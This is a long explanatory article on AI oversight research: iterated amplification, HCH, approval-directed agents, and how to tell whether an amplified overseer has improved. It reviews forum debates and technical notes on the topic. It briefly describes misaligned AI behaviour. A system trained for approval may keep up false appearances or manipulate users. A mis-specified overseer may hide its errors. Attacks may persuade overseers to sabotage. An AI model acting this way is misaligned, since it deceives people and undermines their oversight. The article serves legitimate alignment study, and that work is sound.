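# Judging whether an amplified overseer has improved when there is no explicit objective

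## What is an amplified overseer, and why is there no objective to score it by?

An amplified overseer is a combination of people, AI systems and extra thinking time that its builders hope will judge another AI system's work better than a single person could. Many AI systems are trained on ratings from an overseer, which can be a person, a model or a mixture of both, and training pushes the system towards whatever rates well. The ratings lose their value once the system does things its overseer cannot follow. Several proposals therefore involve building a stronger overseer from a weaker one, then repeating the step. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, uses the name Amplified Oversight for the challenge of combining humans and AI to supervise AI systems even as these surpass human experts.

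A better chess program wins more games, but an overseer that judges transit plans or economic policy has no equivalent of a win, so its builders cannot directly measure whether the latest version decides better than the previous one.

### Approval in place of goals

In December 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later worked at OpenAI, described an agent, Arthur, guided only by the opinion of its human overseer, Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this approval-directed behaviour, in contrast with goal-directed behaviour, where a system picks actions for the outcomes they bring about.

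The approach is attractive because Hugh only has to compare the actions in front of him. An overseer who judged outcomes directly would in principle have to evaluate the entire future of the universe. Christiano also expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, he gets a lackadaisical agent, whereas a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from him.

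The drawback is that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the quality of its decisions cannot exceed the lesser of their two abilities. At chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, and those moves may lose.

Hugh's ratings must also show how much better one action is than another, and only Hugh's own judgement determines those numbers. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge, thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing, and assumes that Hugh knows whether it is sound. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates waiting in front of a sound bridge 0.995, because a delay does little harm, waiting has the higher expected rating, so Arthur waits.

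With the ceiling in place, a capable Arthur is only as useful as Hugh is smart. Christiano's way of finding a smarter Hugh was bootstrapping. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself; that agent, given a long time, can oversee one that is slightly smarter again. The whole chain fits into a single arrangement:

1. Arthur proposes an action, and with some probability the system stops and asks Hugh how he rates it.
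2. Hugh may consult another instance of Arthur before he answers. He oversees that instance too, again with Arthur's help, and so on without end.
3. Hugh's rating joins the examples from which Arthur learns to predict Hugh's ratings.

The regress in the second step is infinite in theory, but training needs only the ratings that Hugh actually gives. Early on, Arthur has seen few ratings and is a poor assistant, so Hugh is effectively working alone. With more examples, Arthur becomes useful, Hugh and Arthur together give better ratings than Hugh did alone, and Arthur learns from those ratings. The overseer that trains Arthur therefore improves as Arthur does. Arthur can also learn from errors that Hugh fails to catch, and these can affect later ratings. Christiano expected the improvement to continue up to the limits of the available technology, provided that the simple overseers approve of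 more powerful ones and can recognise appropriate improvements.

### Amplification and distillation

Christiano later separated the step that strengthens the overseer from the step that trains the agent. A policy here is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does or answers. Amplification builds a stronger policy, A⁺, by using a policy A many times, which takes a lot of computation.

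*Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019) gives a small example. A person has twenty seconds to use a question-answering system, A, to find out whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. Asked directly, A answers "I don't know." So the person asks how to quantify solubility, and A answers that one measures how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. For a litre of water, A gives 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar. The person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt.

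A already had every fact the answer needed, but the person had to supply the plan for which facts to fetch and how to compare them. A⁺ is the combination of person, system and time, and it is slow by design. In the general version of the problem, Christiano allows A⁺ a day, while A runs in a second.

In distillation, developers train a model to quickly give the answers that the person and the copies of A reached slowly. The new model serves as the assistant in the next round, so the person can split questions that were too hard a round earlier into pieces it can handle. If the rounds continued forever and training lost nothing, the result would come close to what Christiano calls HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an idealised person who can put questions to copies of the same person, who can do the same in turn.

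*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the loop into a training procedure. An expert H, in principle a human, takes a question, asks the current model X a fixed number of subquestions, and uses the replies to write an answer. A second model learns to imitate H's choices, which saves the human most of the work. The imitator then answers many new questions with X's help, and X trains on the resulting question-answer pairs. All of these steps run in parallel.

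At the start X answers at random, and the combination is no better than H alone. X then learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. Once X can handle simple parts of a question, H can use its help to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. The combination is only ever modestly smarter than X alone, but a small advantage is enough. If ten agents working together do 10% better than one, X can still learn from them. The group does have to be better, though. In the solubility case anyone with a reference table can check that it is, and the researchers' experiments used toy problems with known answers.

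### What Go has that other tasks lack

A very similar loop, but with a score, produced AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a neural network that starts from completely random play. It is combined with a search algorithm to play games against itself, learns from those games, and then goes back into the search as part of a stronger player. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the technical paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains that the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations before choosing a move, uses both outputs and usually finds much stronger moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the search's choices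 and its estimate is closer to the actual result. The search is the amplification step, and training is the distillation step. Researchers call the general method expert iteration.

In Go, the gain from amplification can be measured. The fully trained network rated 3,055 on the Elo scale without search, and the complete program rated 5,185. A lead of 200 points on this scale means a 75% chance of winning. Every 1,000 training steps, the latest version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far, and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. Between equally strong players, luck alone would produce such a result about one time in fifty.

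Christiano drew the parallel with his own proposal a day after DeepMind's announcement, in a post now on the LessWrong forum as paulfchristiano (2019), *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. He mistakenly included in the amplification step a "rollout" to see who wins. Rollouts are DeepMind's term for fast games that a program plays through to the end, and a forum user, fig, pointed out in *fig's shortform* that AlphaGo Zero's search doesn't use them. During a search, the program relies on its own estimates. The score enters afterwards, when the results of finished games are used to correct those estimates and when a match decides which network is kept.

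From move to move, the Go program relies on its own judgement much as an amplified overseer would, but every game ends with a winner. One commenter on the post argued that this keeps the network from departing from reality entirely, and Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. Christiano and colleagues say the key difference between the two methods is that amplification has no external objective. According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), expert iteration reinforces a training signal that already exists, while amplification builds one from scratch. That signal comes from human judgements about very small tasks, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, and about how the small tasks add up to the large one.

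### Why nobody can write the score down

A precise statement of what people want from a capable system would be extremely complicated, and Christiano regards articulating it as a massive project. For example, "minimise the probability that the bridge falls down" is easy to state but leaves out nearly everything else people want from a bridge. Waiting for results does not solve the problem either, because people often care about consequences that take years or decades to arrive.

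Christiano and colleagues consider the choice between two designs for a public transit system. One could gather data on the long-term health of transit systems and train a model to predict it, but each new data point takes ten years to arrive. One could instead train a model to imitate human opinions of the designs, but those opinions may be very far from the best available judgement.

Developers can always get two training signals, imitation and approval, but neither is the goal. Copying people does not produce a system that improves on them. Training for approval teaches the system what looks good to people, and if developers optimise hard for user-reported satisfaction, it may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

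For the transit designs, the amplification proposal is to split the comparison into usefulness, total cost and possible risks, then split those into smaller questions, such as which groups of riders each design serves badly, how often the system will be out of service, and what comparable projects cost to build. Copies of the model answer these questions and a human combines the answers, which requires value judgements such as how to trade immediate costs against distant ones and which risks are acceptable. The objective therefore exists only in how the human combines the answers. According to the same paper, developers with an external measure of quality would not need the human's decomposition. They could let an AI search for whatever predictor worked best. So the cases that call for amplification are those where nobody can score the result.

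Christiano leaves "good" undefined and instead asks for a transformation that turns any policy into a better one. "Better" here means roughly that people would be at least as happy with the new policy as with the old one.

Extra help can fail to improve an overseer, so someone has to check its effect. Jain and colleagues studied people who verify facts in AI outputs and found that an AI assistant raised their accuracy. But people relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its explanation, confidence and own label, and their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. The researchers could measure accuracy because a factual claim is right or wrong. If someone comparing transit designs relied too much on an assistant in the same way, it wouldn't show up in any score for at least a decade.

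### Three questions about improvement

"Has the overseer improved?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

One question is whether a particular decision is better than another. Most people can see, without a theory of good answers, that "Sugar, by a factor of about six" is a better answer than "I don't know".

A few better decisions don't establish that the new overseer is better than the last one across the situations it will meet. An overseer that works by splitting questions up could get better at problems that divide neatly and worse at those that have to be considered as a whole. AlphaGo Zero's developers could use a 400-game match to settle whether a new version was better. Without such a test, somebody has to compare two overseers on a sample of their judgements, and that person may be less capable than either overseer.

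Another question is whether the whole sequence of overseers leads somewhere good. Even in Go, where every game has a clear winner, measuring progress across a sequence of programs took separate evidence. Silver and colleagues tied their rating scale to AlphaGo's matches against two human professionals, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because the programs' ratings otherwise came out unrealistically high, which they attributed to self-play. With overseers, it is uncertain whether the changes are improvements at all, as well as how large they are. The forum post *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Christiano's warning that an agent that inherits a distorted version of its overseer's preferences will prefer successors that share the distortion, which may then persist or drift further. He hopes that a "corrigible" agent would be an exception, because it wants its successors to share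 the overseer's preferences even where its own copy of them is imperfect.

### Greater ability and unchanged aims

An overseer can also become more able while what it is trying to do changes, and a single score for success would not separate the two. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) illustrates the difference with imaginary Go players. (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification.) A system is aligned, roughly, if it is trying to do what its overseers want. One player is aligned but weak, because it is trying to win but loses to moderately skilled opponents. Another is capable but misaligned, because it rates board positions more or less arbitrarily and searches very skilfully for ways to reach the ones it rates highly, whether or not they win the game.

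AlphaGo Zero could in principle slide towards the second type. If it mistakenly assigned a high value to a bad position, it would search for ways to reach that position. But the search also examines what follows from the position and corrects the biased estimates, so it improves aims and ability together. Retraining the network loses a little of both, since the network only approximates the search. The program works, so the gains must be larger than the losses. AlexMennen wants the same balance for amplification: more computation adds ability, the human overseer corrects the aims, and distillation does no more damage than the next amplification can repair. The analogy is weakest at the repair, because amplification relies on a person to notice a mistaken value, whereas in Go, play under fixed rules exposes it.

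In his AlphaGo Zero post, Christiano hopes that if the starting policy is close enough to aligned, letting it think longer may make it both smarter and more aligned. He was warier in 2014, when he listed among his main concerns that thinking for a very long time might change a person's priorities or convince them that they were living in a simulation. At the time, he proposed asking what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions, and changing overseers gradually with the help of the assistants available at each stage.

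Aligned parts also do not guarantee an aligned whole. A critique by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, of Christiano's proposal gives the example of subagents inside a system that uses Hessian-free optimisation, a numerical technique for training neural networks. None of the subagents understands the technique, so none can tell whether the larger system is using it for good or evil. The assumption that "any system composed of aligned subagents is aligned" is therefore false in general. The critic wanted a narrower assumption that is true, but did not know which one Christiano had in mind.

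## What do amplification proposals mean by a better policy?

In *Capability amplification* (written in October 2016 and reposted in 2019), paulfchristiano makes the idea of a better policy more precise, then works out which policies people could reach by improving on the ones they have.

The amplified policy, A⁺, has to be strictly better than the original policy, A. Its builders have a day to produce its answers, during which they can run and question as many copies of A as they like and think for themselves. After that, A⁺ outputs nothing in response to further observations, so one way for a policy to be better is to keep responding through a longer sequence of observations. The process can start from the trivial policy ∅, which never outputs anything. Its amplification, ∅⁺, is whatever people can do from scratch.

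Christiano thought this should be easier than building a good policy outright, because the builders start from a policy that is only slightly weaker and can take far more time than A does. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied under the post that a slightly weaker policy is no help by itself, because anyone who could efficiently turn a weak policy into a stronger one could start with a neural network with random weights, repeat the step, and solve the whole problem. Shah found the extra time and computation more promising. He was fairly optimistic that a person who thought for long enough could outperform people as they are now, but amplification needs this to happen in a particular structured way.

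### A ranking with gaps

paulfchristiano writes A ⪰ B to mean that people are "at least as happy" with A as with B. They compare the two one situation at a time, and A has to at least match B in every situation they expect to meet in practice.

Suppose a city's transport office is choosing among three overseers: a person working alone, a team whose members each see only a piece of the question, and the same team with an editor who reads everything. The office rates each overseer out of ten on two kinds of question. One is checking a budget, which can be done line by line. The other is deciding whether a plan for the whole network makes sense, which can't be split neatly into parts.

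| Overseer | Budgets | Whole plans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Team | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Team with an editor | 9 | 7 | 8 |

The team with an editor does at least as well as the other two on both kinds of question, so it ranks above them. But neither the person alone nor the team without an editor ranks above the other, because the team is better on budgets and worse on whole plans. Shah replied more generally that ⪰ looks like a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked.

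If the office built the team by amplifying the person, it has not met Christiano's standard, however much better the team is at budgets. Where the team does worse than the person, the office could pass on the person's own answer instead, but someone would have to recognize which answer is better.

Another commenter, Hoagy, suggested an easy way to close the gaps by comparing how happy we are with each policy on average, over the situations we expect. If budgets and whole plans come up equally often, the team now beats the person by 6.5 to 5.5. An office that looked only at the averages would miss the drop from 6 to 4 in its judgement of whole plans. Hoagy conceded that the averaged version is "clearly much weaker".

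Averaging also needs information that ⪰ does not. The office has to forecast how often each kind of question will come up. If more than two thirds of the questions concern whole plans, the person alone has the higher average. The office also has to decide how much a point on plans is worth relative to a point on budgets. If it is worth three, the person alone scores higher even when the two kinds are equally common. Christiano's definition needs neither judgment because it compares policies only within a situation. But real overseers face thousands of kinds of question, and one foreseeable loss is enough to leave a pair unranked, so his ranking would seldom settle which of two overseers to keep.

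### Which policies people can reach

A⁺ takes a day to run, so developers need something faster to deploy. paulfchristiano therefore considers a class 𝒜 of policies that people can run efficiently, such as those that a ten-layer neural network can implement. A policy C is reachable from A if either of these holds:

- A⁺ ⪰ C.
- Some policy B in 𝒜 is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

A route from A to C is a chain of fast policies in which the amplification of each policy is at least as good as the next policy. The next policy can be worse than the amplification, which allows for losses in training. The better people are at amplification, the more policies they can reach, and ideally they could get from ∅ to every policy in 𝒜.

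Christiano also describes the chain as one where each policy is "no better than the amplification of the previous policy". Shah noticed that with a partial order, this could also allow a policy that is unranked against that amplification. Suppose amplifying A gives an overseer with the same ratings as the person alone, 5 on budgets and 6 on plans. The team, with 9 and 4, is not better than that overseer, because the two are unranked. The team would then count as reachable from A, although nothing in the process can produce a 9 on budgets. Shah's rewording, that each amplification must be at least as good as the subsequent policy, removes the problem. It also matches Christiano's own two-part definition, so only the restatement was faulty.

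A chain can satisfy the definition without getting better at every step. Chris Leong, also replying under the post, observed that people may amplify a policy, select something worse than the result, and amplify that, and that a worse policy may produce a better result when amplified than a better policy would. For example, an assistant that shows its working may get slightly fewer answers right than a rival that doesn't, but a person who can see the working may catch and fix the mistakes, and may therefore do better with that assistant than with the rival. Leong didn't find reachability very useful without a method for choosing which worse policy to amplify, and he doubted that this problem was tractable. Hoagy agreed, because there are exponentially many policies no better than A⁺ and no clear way to identify the ones that would surpass it when amplified.

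This would be a serious problem for a developer who wanted to use reachability as a plan. Someone who always keeps the policy with the best answers could get stuck at a worse policy than a better-chosen chain would reach. The definition can still rule policies out, because if no chain leads to C, even a developer who chooses perfectly at every step can't reach it.

Leong's point also explains why the definition is roundabout. Shah had expected a simpler one, in which C is reachable from A if amplifying A enough times gives a policy at least as good as C. Under that version, he pointed out, B could be reachable from A, and C from B, without C being reachable from A. This can happen only if amplifying a worse policy sometimes gives a better result. If A⁺ ⪰ B always guaranteed A⁺⁺ ⪰ B⁺, and so on for further rounds, then amplifying A enough times would match anything that amplifying B could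 achieve.

### Obstructions

An obstruction is a division of 𝒜 into two parts, 𝓛 and 𝓗, such that no policy in 𝓛 has an amplification as good as even one policy in 𝓗. paulfchristiano calls obstructions dual to reachability, meaning that if some policies are unreachable, an obstruction separates them from the rest.

To see why, let 𝓛 contain ∅ and every policy reachable from it, and let 𝓗 contain the rest. If the amplification of a policy in 𝓛 matched a policy in 𝓗, the second policy would be reachable and would belong in 𝓛, so the division is an obstruction. Conversely, given any obstruction with ∅ in 𝓛, no policy in 𝓗 is reachable, because a chain from ∅ to such a policy would have to cross from 𝓛 to 𝓗 at some step, and the obstruction rules out every such step. Researchers can therefore look both for amplification methods that reach more policies and for obstructions that put the rest out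 of reach, until every policy is known to be either reachable or unreachable.

Christiano suggests that anyone who finds an obstruction should then ask whether "good behavior" even makes sense for the policies in 𝓗. The commenter rmoehn thought this was circular, because dividing 𝒜 into 𝓛 and 𝓗 requires a definition of good behaviour. rmoehn guessed that the idea might be to amplify policies until they can't be improved further and let 𝓗 be whatever is still unreachable, without knowing what those policies are like. This is still circular, because the definition of reachability already uses ⪰.

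An example in the post's appendix is more helpful, because anyone can follow it without a view on what good behaviour is. Suppose Christiano's brain encodes a random function f, which takes a string of bits and returns one bit. The only way to find the value of f for a string is to give him the string, one bit per second, and ask. An amplification procedure that lasts N seconds can use f on strings of length N, but never on a string of length N + 1. Repeating the procedure doesn't help, because he still has only N seconds each time.

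Whether the missing values matter is another question, and Christiano's answer depends on what f is about:

- If the values are just random bits, other random bits would do as well, and people lose nothing.
- If they are important for making accurate predictions, a policy without them may lose out to a competitor that has them.
- If they are about his own values, he thinks the situation is tolerable. An agent could still understand that people don't want anything terrible to happen, want to stay in control, and don't want their agent to fall behind its competitors. It would have to be especially conservative, or risk doing terrible things in the short term, until it learned more.

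In a reply, Дмитрий Зеленский disputed the last case, arguing that computers think faster than people, so an agent with a poor grasp of what counts as terrible could do catastrophic harm while people were still formally in control.

rmoehn's objection holds for only part of the argument. People don't need a standard of good behaviour to prove that some outputs are out of reach, but they do need one to say that a policy with those outputs would be better.

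### The limit of repeated amplification

Let H be what a person does with every available tool except A. An amplification procedure is then a simple computation that calls H and A. Since ∅ contributes nothing, ∅⁺ calls only H. The next amplification, ∅⁺⁺, calls H and ∅⁺, so it also reduces to calls to H. The same is true of every later round, although the number of calls grows exponentially.

paulfchristiano expects that, under "simple ergodicity assumptions", the sequence will converge to a fixed point, Ω, a policy that further amplification leaves unchanged. Nobody could compute Ω, but it has a short description in terms of H. He calls it the "optimal" policy (the quotation marks are his) and says it is very similar to HCH.

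In *Humans Consulting HCH*, paulfchristiano (2018) describes HCH by giving a person named Hugh a question-answering machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Christiano considered this the best way so far to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems.

The consultations might never end. If Hugh passes on every question unchanged, he creates an infinite tower of Hughs in which nobody does any work. Vaniver, a commenter, answered that Hugh should deal with whatever he can and split up only what is too complicated. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the research organisation Ought, gives the example of a worker who has to find 351 × 5,019. The worker can ask somebody else for 300 × 5,019, collect the other parts in the same way, and combine the results.

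The definition may also have several solutions. If Hugh simply repeats what the machine tells him on some question, any answer to that question satisfies the definition. The commenter cousin_it imagined a worse case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes Hugh into returning the same answer. paulfchristiano agreed that HCH is not unique when the chain of questions has no end, and said that ruling out a bad solution would take work. Starting from ∅ settles the simple case, because the machine is silent at first and Hugh keeps repeating its silence. But developers would approximate HCH by other means, and cousin_it asked whether the approximation would reach the right solution.

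The standard Ω sets is an upper limit on what amplification can achieve, as paulfchristiano reasons in *Capability amplification*. Every amplification procedure is also a way for copies of H to work together, so if nobody can organise the copies to accomplish a task, no amplification procedure will reach a policy that accomplishes it. Researchers can therefore look for ways to organise people before they train anything.

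The inference depends on better policies producing better results when amplified, which Leong questioned. Ω comes from amplifying ∅ repeatedly, but a chain can go through a worse policy that happens to amplify well, and could in principle reach a policy better than Ω. Being close to Ω also doesn't make a policy good, because Ω shares any bad habit of H's that no amount of consultation corrects.

### A relativity textbook without calculus

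Christiano's test case is writing a very good textbook on general relativity, using copies of H who each work for one day and have never encountered calculus. The obvious approaches need at least one copy to understand the theory, and there may be no way to teach it to H in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies, who together would still have to write sentences that explain relativity correctly, though no single copy understands it. Christiano says this "sounds like a hard problem". He thinks the most interesting obstacle to study with human participants is concepts that are slightly too complicated for any one copy.

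paulfchristiano was more hopeful when cousin_it asked about a specific case. Suppose there are ten levels of people, and each person has one day and can ask ten questions of the level below. cousin_it wanted to know the hardest problem they could solve. paulfchristiano answered that going from no calculus to general relativity was "in the ballpark", although it was hard to know and most people were less optimistic. The full tree would contain about 1.1 billion working days, or roughly three million years. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like for the people at each level, but nobody in the thread answered.

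Christiano's estimate assumed that people can pass each other pointers. A pointer is a label for a piece of data, which a person can open or pass on unread. Ought explains that without pointers, the group could not sort a list of a million items, because nobody could hand the list to the first worker. Pointers let the group carry out any computation, because each worker can perform one step of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, while looking only at the current position on its tape.

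In principle, people who know no calculus could execute a program that writes the textbook. They would understand neither the program nor the book, like the subagents in MIRI's critique, which cannot tell what the larger system is doing. Whether the book explained relativity correctly would depend on the program, not on the workers' judgement. The limit of amplification can therefore be very capable without being anybody's enlightened judgement.

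Ought describes a milder version of the same worry. Even if every worker does their best with what they can see and no step looks like a mistake, failures may go unnoticed because nobody sees the whole task. Ought suggests a command that turns the whole tree of work into data that workers can inspect. But they would have to inspect it in small pieces too, and Ought expects that to be difficult, probably for the same reasons as the original problem.

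### What "happy with" leaves open

If people could say, for every situation and every pair of policies, which policy they were happier with, Christiano's definitions would determine which policies rank above which, which are reachable, and where the obstructions are. But people have to supply both these judgments and the list of situations that might arise, so a situation nobody thought of doesn't count against a policy.

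The phrase "at least as happy" also leaves open when people give their verdict and how much they know then. A transit plan may please everyone on the day they read it and look very different ten years later. Ought would like a guarantee that for any task and any "achievable" quality of solution (the quotation marks are in the original), some finite amount of computation is enough to reach that quality. This guarantee has the same gap because it presupposes a measure of quality.

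HCH could in principle supply the missing verdicts. paulfchristiano describes versions of HCH that people could build, such as a model that predicts what a person would say after consulting the model itself. He hopes that, at best, such a system would be as capable as the underlying predictor and would agree with the person's enlightened judgement, "e.g. as evaluated by HCH". He notes a trade-off between these two hopes, since a more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect their interests.

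If "we are happier with A" meant "HCH would be happier with A", the comparison would be precise for any given person and rules of consultation. But nobody could compute it, and if HCH judged itself, it could approve of its own mistaken standard. For now, ordinary people have to judge, unless overseers can be compared by what they know, as in Christiano's later work on ascription universality. In *Capability amplification*, he acknowledged that the problem might turn out to be a restatement of the one he started with. He thought it was less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined, and better suited to researchers with a philosophical focus than to those in machine learning.

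## Which informal judgements do the proposals rely on?

Nobody can compute HCH's answers, so at every round of amplification people have to judge whether the new overseer is better than the old one. Christiano's proposals depend on five beliefs about how well people can do this. He usually states them in a sentence or two, as expectations, and supports them mostly with analogies, small examples and his own estimates.

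### Recognising a better overseer

Bootstrapping works only if simple overseers approve of more powerful ones and are "able to recognize appropriate improvements", as Christiano put it in 2014. In Go, a match can show whether a new version is better, but without such a test, the current overseer has to judge whether a change is an improvement.

The belief is plausible because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. A wrong choice also need not be permanent, because an approval-directed agent can change its reasoning, and even its overseer, if Hugh approves. It will also look for flaws in its design if he wants it to.

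The belief is false if a bad successor can pass for a good one. Christiano considered what would happen if Hugh accidentally specified the wrong overseer. That overseer would have a reason to approve only of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, who would otherwise notice the problem and fix it. Christiano wasn't very worried, because he thought a botched attempt to specify Hugh would probably fail harmlessly rather than produce some other mind of Hugh's ability. He thought the exceptions were mostly obscure, but he singled out agents that learn about Hugh's approval from examples as particularly likely to have problems. In a later note, he wrote that the approach could work for AI systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, and that these were most similar to learning from examples. His main exception therefore applies to the kind of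 AI system developers build.

People may also see an improvement because they expect one. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human judges of AI systems, suggests that even highly trained judges may assume a model is very competent, since otherwise nobody would pay them to evaluate it, and may therefore start out believing it is competent or well-intentioned on the task in front of them. Someone who knows an overseer is the amplified version of the last one has a similar reason to favour it before reading any of its verdicts.

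### What the overseer can foresee

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, asked why it matters if an agent suggests something the overseer can't follow, since the overseer could give the suggestion a low rating. This would limit the agent to the overseer's level, but amplification could raise that level later.

Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. If the overseer insists on understanding why such an action works, the agent can't take it until amplification has made both the overseer and the agent much more capable. By then there will be another action whose reasons are even harder to discover. The agent would fall behind a rival whose developers trained it on results without asking for reasons.

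The overseer could instead approve X because similar actions have turned out well before. Christiano thought this reasoning was too important to leave out, but it means the agent may know something about X that the overseer doesn't, such as why X only looks good. Dai replied that people who act for themselves run the same risk. Someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks might try various defences and find one that merely stops the detector from reporting attacks. They would then use it more and more because the reports look good.

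Christiano had argued that overseers understand why their own sophisticated decisions work. Dai pointed out that this can't always be true if overseers sometimes rely on past success. An overseer that demands reasons will therefore reject improvements it can't follow. If it relies on results instead, it has to wait for them, which may take ten years for a transit plan.

### Thinking longer with the same priorities

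Giving an overseer more time makes sense only if the overseer will still judge by the same standards, but with better information. Developers who believe this will happen can use "what Hugh would say after more thought" in place of a definition of what is good.

There is some evidence that help improves people's thinking. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites research in which access to an AI assistant significantly improved people's forecasts. It suggests that assistants can help people spell out their reasoning, consider other viewpoints and adjust their confidence, even if the assistants' own knowledge is imperfect. But forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, and there is no comparable check for a change in what someone cares about.

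Christiano worried that long reflection might change a person's priorities, most of all in an earlier proposal of his that defined what is good through what he called a truly outlandish process of reflection. He preferred a few hours at a desk because a person's behavior over that time is easier to predict, and they have less chance to follow an unanticipated line of thought.

The limit of a few hours applies only to each sitting, and amplification combines many sittings. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, shows how long the total could become. Zhu supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. If someone with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years to match one year of that person's progress, and the same ratio holds from 160 to 140 and from 140 to 120, someone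 with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in two billion years.

Zhu uses the calculation to argue that ordinary reasoners can make a great deal of progress. Copies of Hugh could also spend those two billion years on the question of what a transport system is for. Each copy would work on it for only an afternoon, but they would pass on their findings to one another, and nobody knows what they would eventually conclude.

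A change of priorities would also be hard to detect. Suppose an overseer prefers the cheaper of two transit plans after an afternoon's work, but after a month's work prefers the one that serves the outer suburbs. It may have learned something about the suburbs, or it may have started to care more about them. The verdict is the same either way, so the people checking it would have to examine the reasoning, which may seem sensible at every step.

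Zhu also considers the possibility that an assistant could accidentally lead its operator to a drastic conclusion while thinking only in ways the operator approves of. He calls the problem potentially severe but not a dealbreaker, because a clever human assistant could do the same and because more rational people are harder to lead astray. He adds that some people may be rational enough to reach only correct conclusions if they think for a long time without anyone trying to manipulate them. He offers no evidence for this, and it would be hard to get any without already knowing which conclusions are correct.

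In a discussion with Dai, Christiano granted that even if he found a good starting point for amplification, the question "Can we avoid value drift over the process of deliberation?" would remain open.

### Small changes and large ones

Christiano wanted to change overseers gradually because he thought small changes were more predictable than large ones. People who rely on this belief never have to compare a very powerful overseer directly with a person.

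Amplification and distillation are designed to increase capability in small steps. Zhu explains that each newly distilled agent is stronger than the agent A it replaces, but much weaker than the amplified version of A that trains it. The system doing the checking should therefore always be more capable than the system it checks.

A small improvement is harder to see than a large one. In a discussion of reward design, Christiano imagined estimating what one cup of coffee does for Alice's life by predicting how happy she will be in a year if she drinks it and if she doesn't, then subtracting. The errors in the two predictions would be much larger than the effect of the coffee. He suggested asking the overseer to compare the two options directly, hoping that its error would then depend on the size of the difference between them.

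If that hope fails, checking small steps takes many scores. Suppose someone scores overseers out of 100, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. To be fairly confident that an improvement is real, they want the average difference to be twice its standard error. For an improvement of *d* points, this takes about 200/*d*² pairs of scores. Checking a single ten-point improvement therefore takes two pairs, while checking ten one-point improvements takes 200 pairs each, or 2,000 in total. Even 2,000 pairs would not correct for errors that always leaned the same way.

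Christiano's argument is stronger on safety than on progress. A small change is less likely to have unexpected effects, but people may be unable to tell whether it was an improvement, and losses they don't notice can accumulate.

### Reducing hard questions to easy ones

An overseer that splits up a hard question replaces expert judgement of the whole with many ordinary judgements of the parts. This works only if the question can be split and people answer the parts well.

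Some tasks that look indivisible can be divided. Zhu points out that working on a mathematical problem can be split into thinking of possible approaches and trying each one, and that thinking of approaches can be split further into looking at particular features of the problem and recalling similar problems.

Christiano tested a visual case with a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving, who has proposed overseeing AI through debate. Two debaters try to convince a judge about what an image contains. One may claim that it shows a cat because the ears are pointy, then support this with a simpler claim about the lines where an ear meets the background. If they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, and he thought this pretty strongly suggested that amplification could classify images.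 But three rounds are very little evidence, and every dispute ended in a pixel that the judge could inspect. A dispute about whether a transit plan is fair might not end in anything so easy to check.

People can also give biased answers to easy questions. If they underrate rare disasters, they may do so in each small question about a transit plan's risks, and the combined answer will underrate them too. *Confirmation bias* describes a bias that would work this way, because a judge who presumes that a model is competent brings that presumption to every small question.

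### High- and low-bandwidth oversight

What people have to judge depends heavily on how small the pieces of a task are. William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) identifies two kinds of overseer in Christiano's writing. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who spends between fifteen minutes and a day on each task, reads as much of it as time allows, and only has to try to be helpful. A low-bandwidth overseer is allowed to look only at inputs from a limited set, and passes everything else unread to other copies of the overseer.

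Christiano explains the restriction in *Universality and security amplification*. He calls a series of messages an attack if it makes an overseer stop cooperating, such as a clever argument that persuades the overseer to sabotage the group. Asking ten copies of the same person doesn't help, because the argument would persuade all ten. He therefore proposes breaking every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

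He measures simplicity by how likely a question is to come up. Imagine that he picks questions at random by various methods, and that half the time he picks a random question and then takes one of its subquestions. If µ(*Q*) is the probability of getting question *Q*, its complexity is

*k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*),

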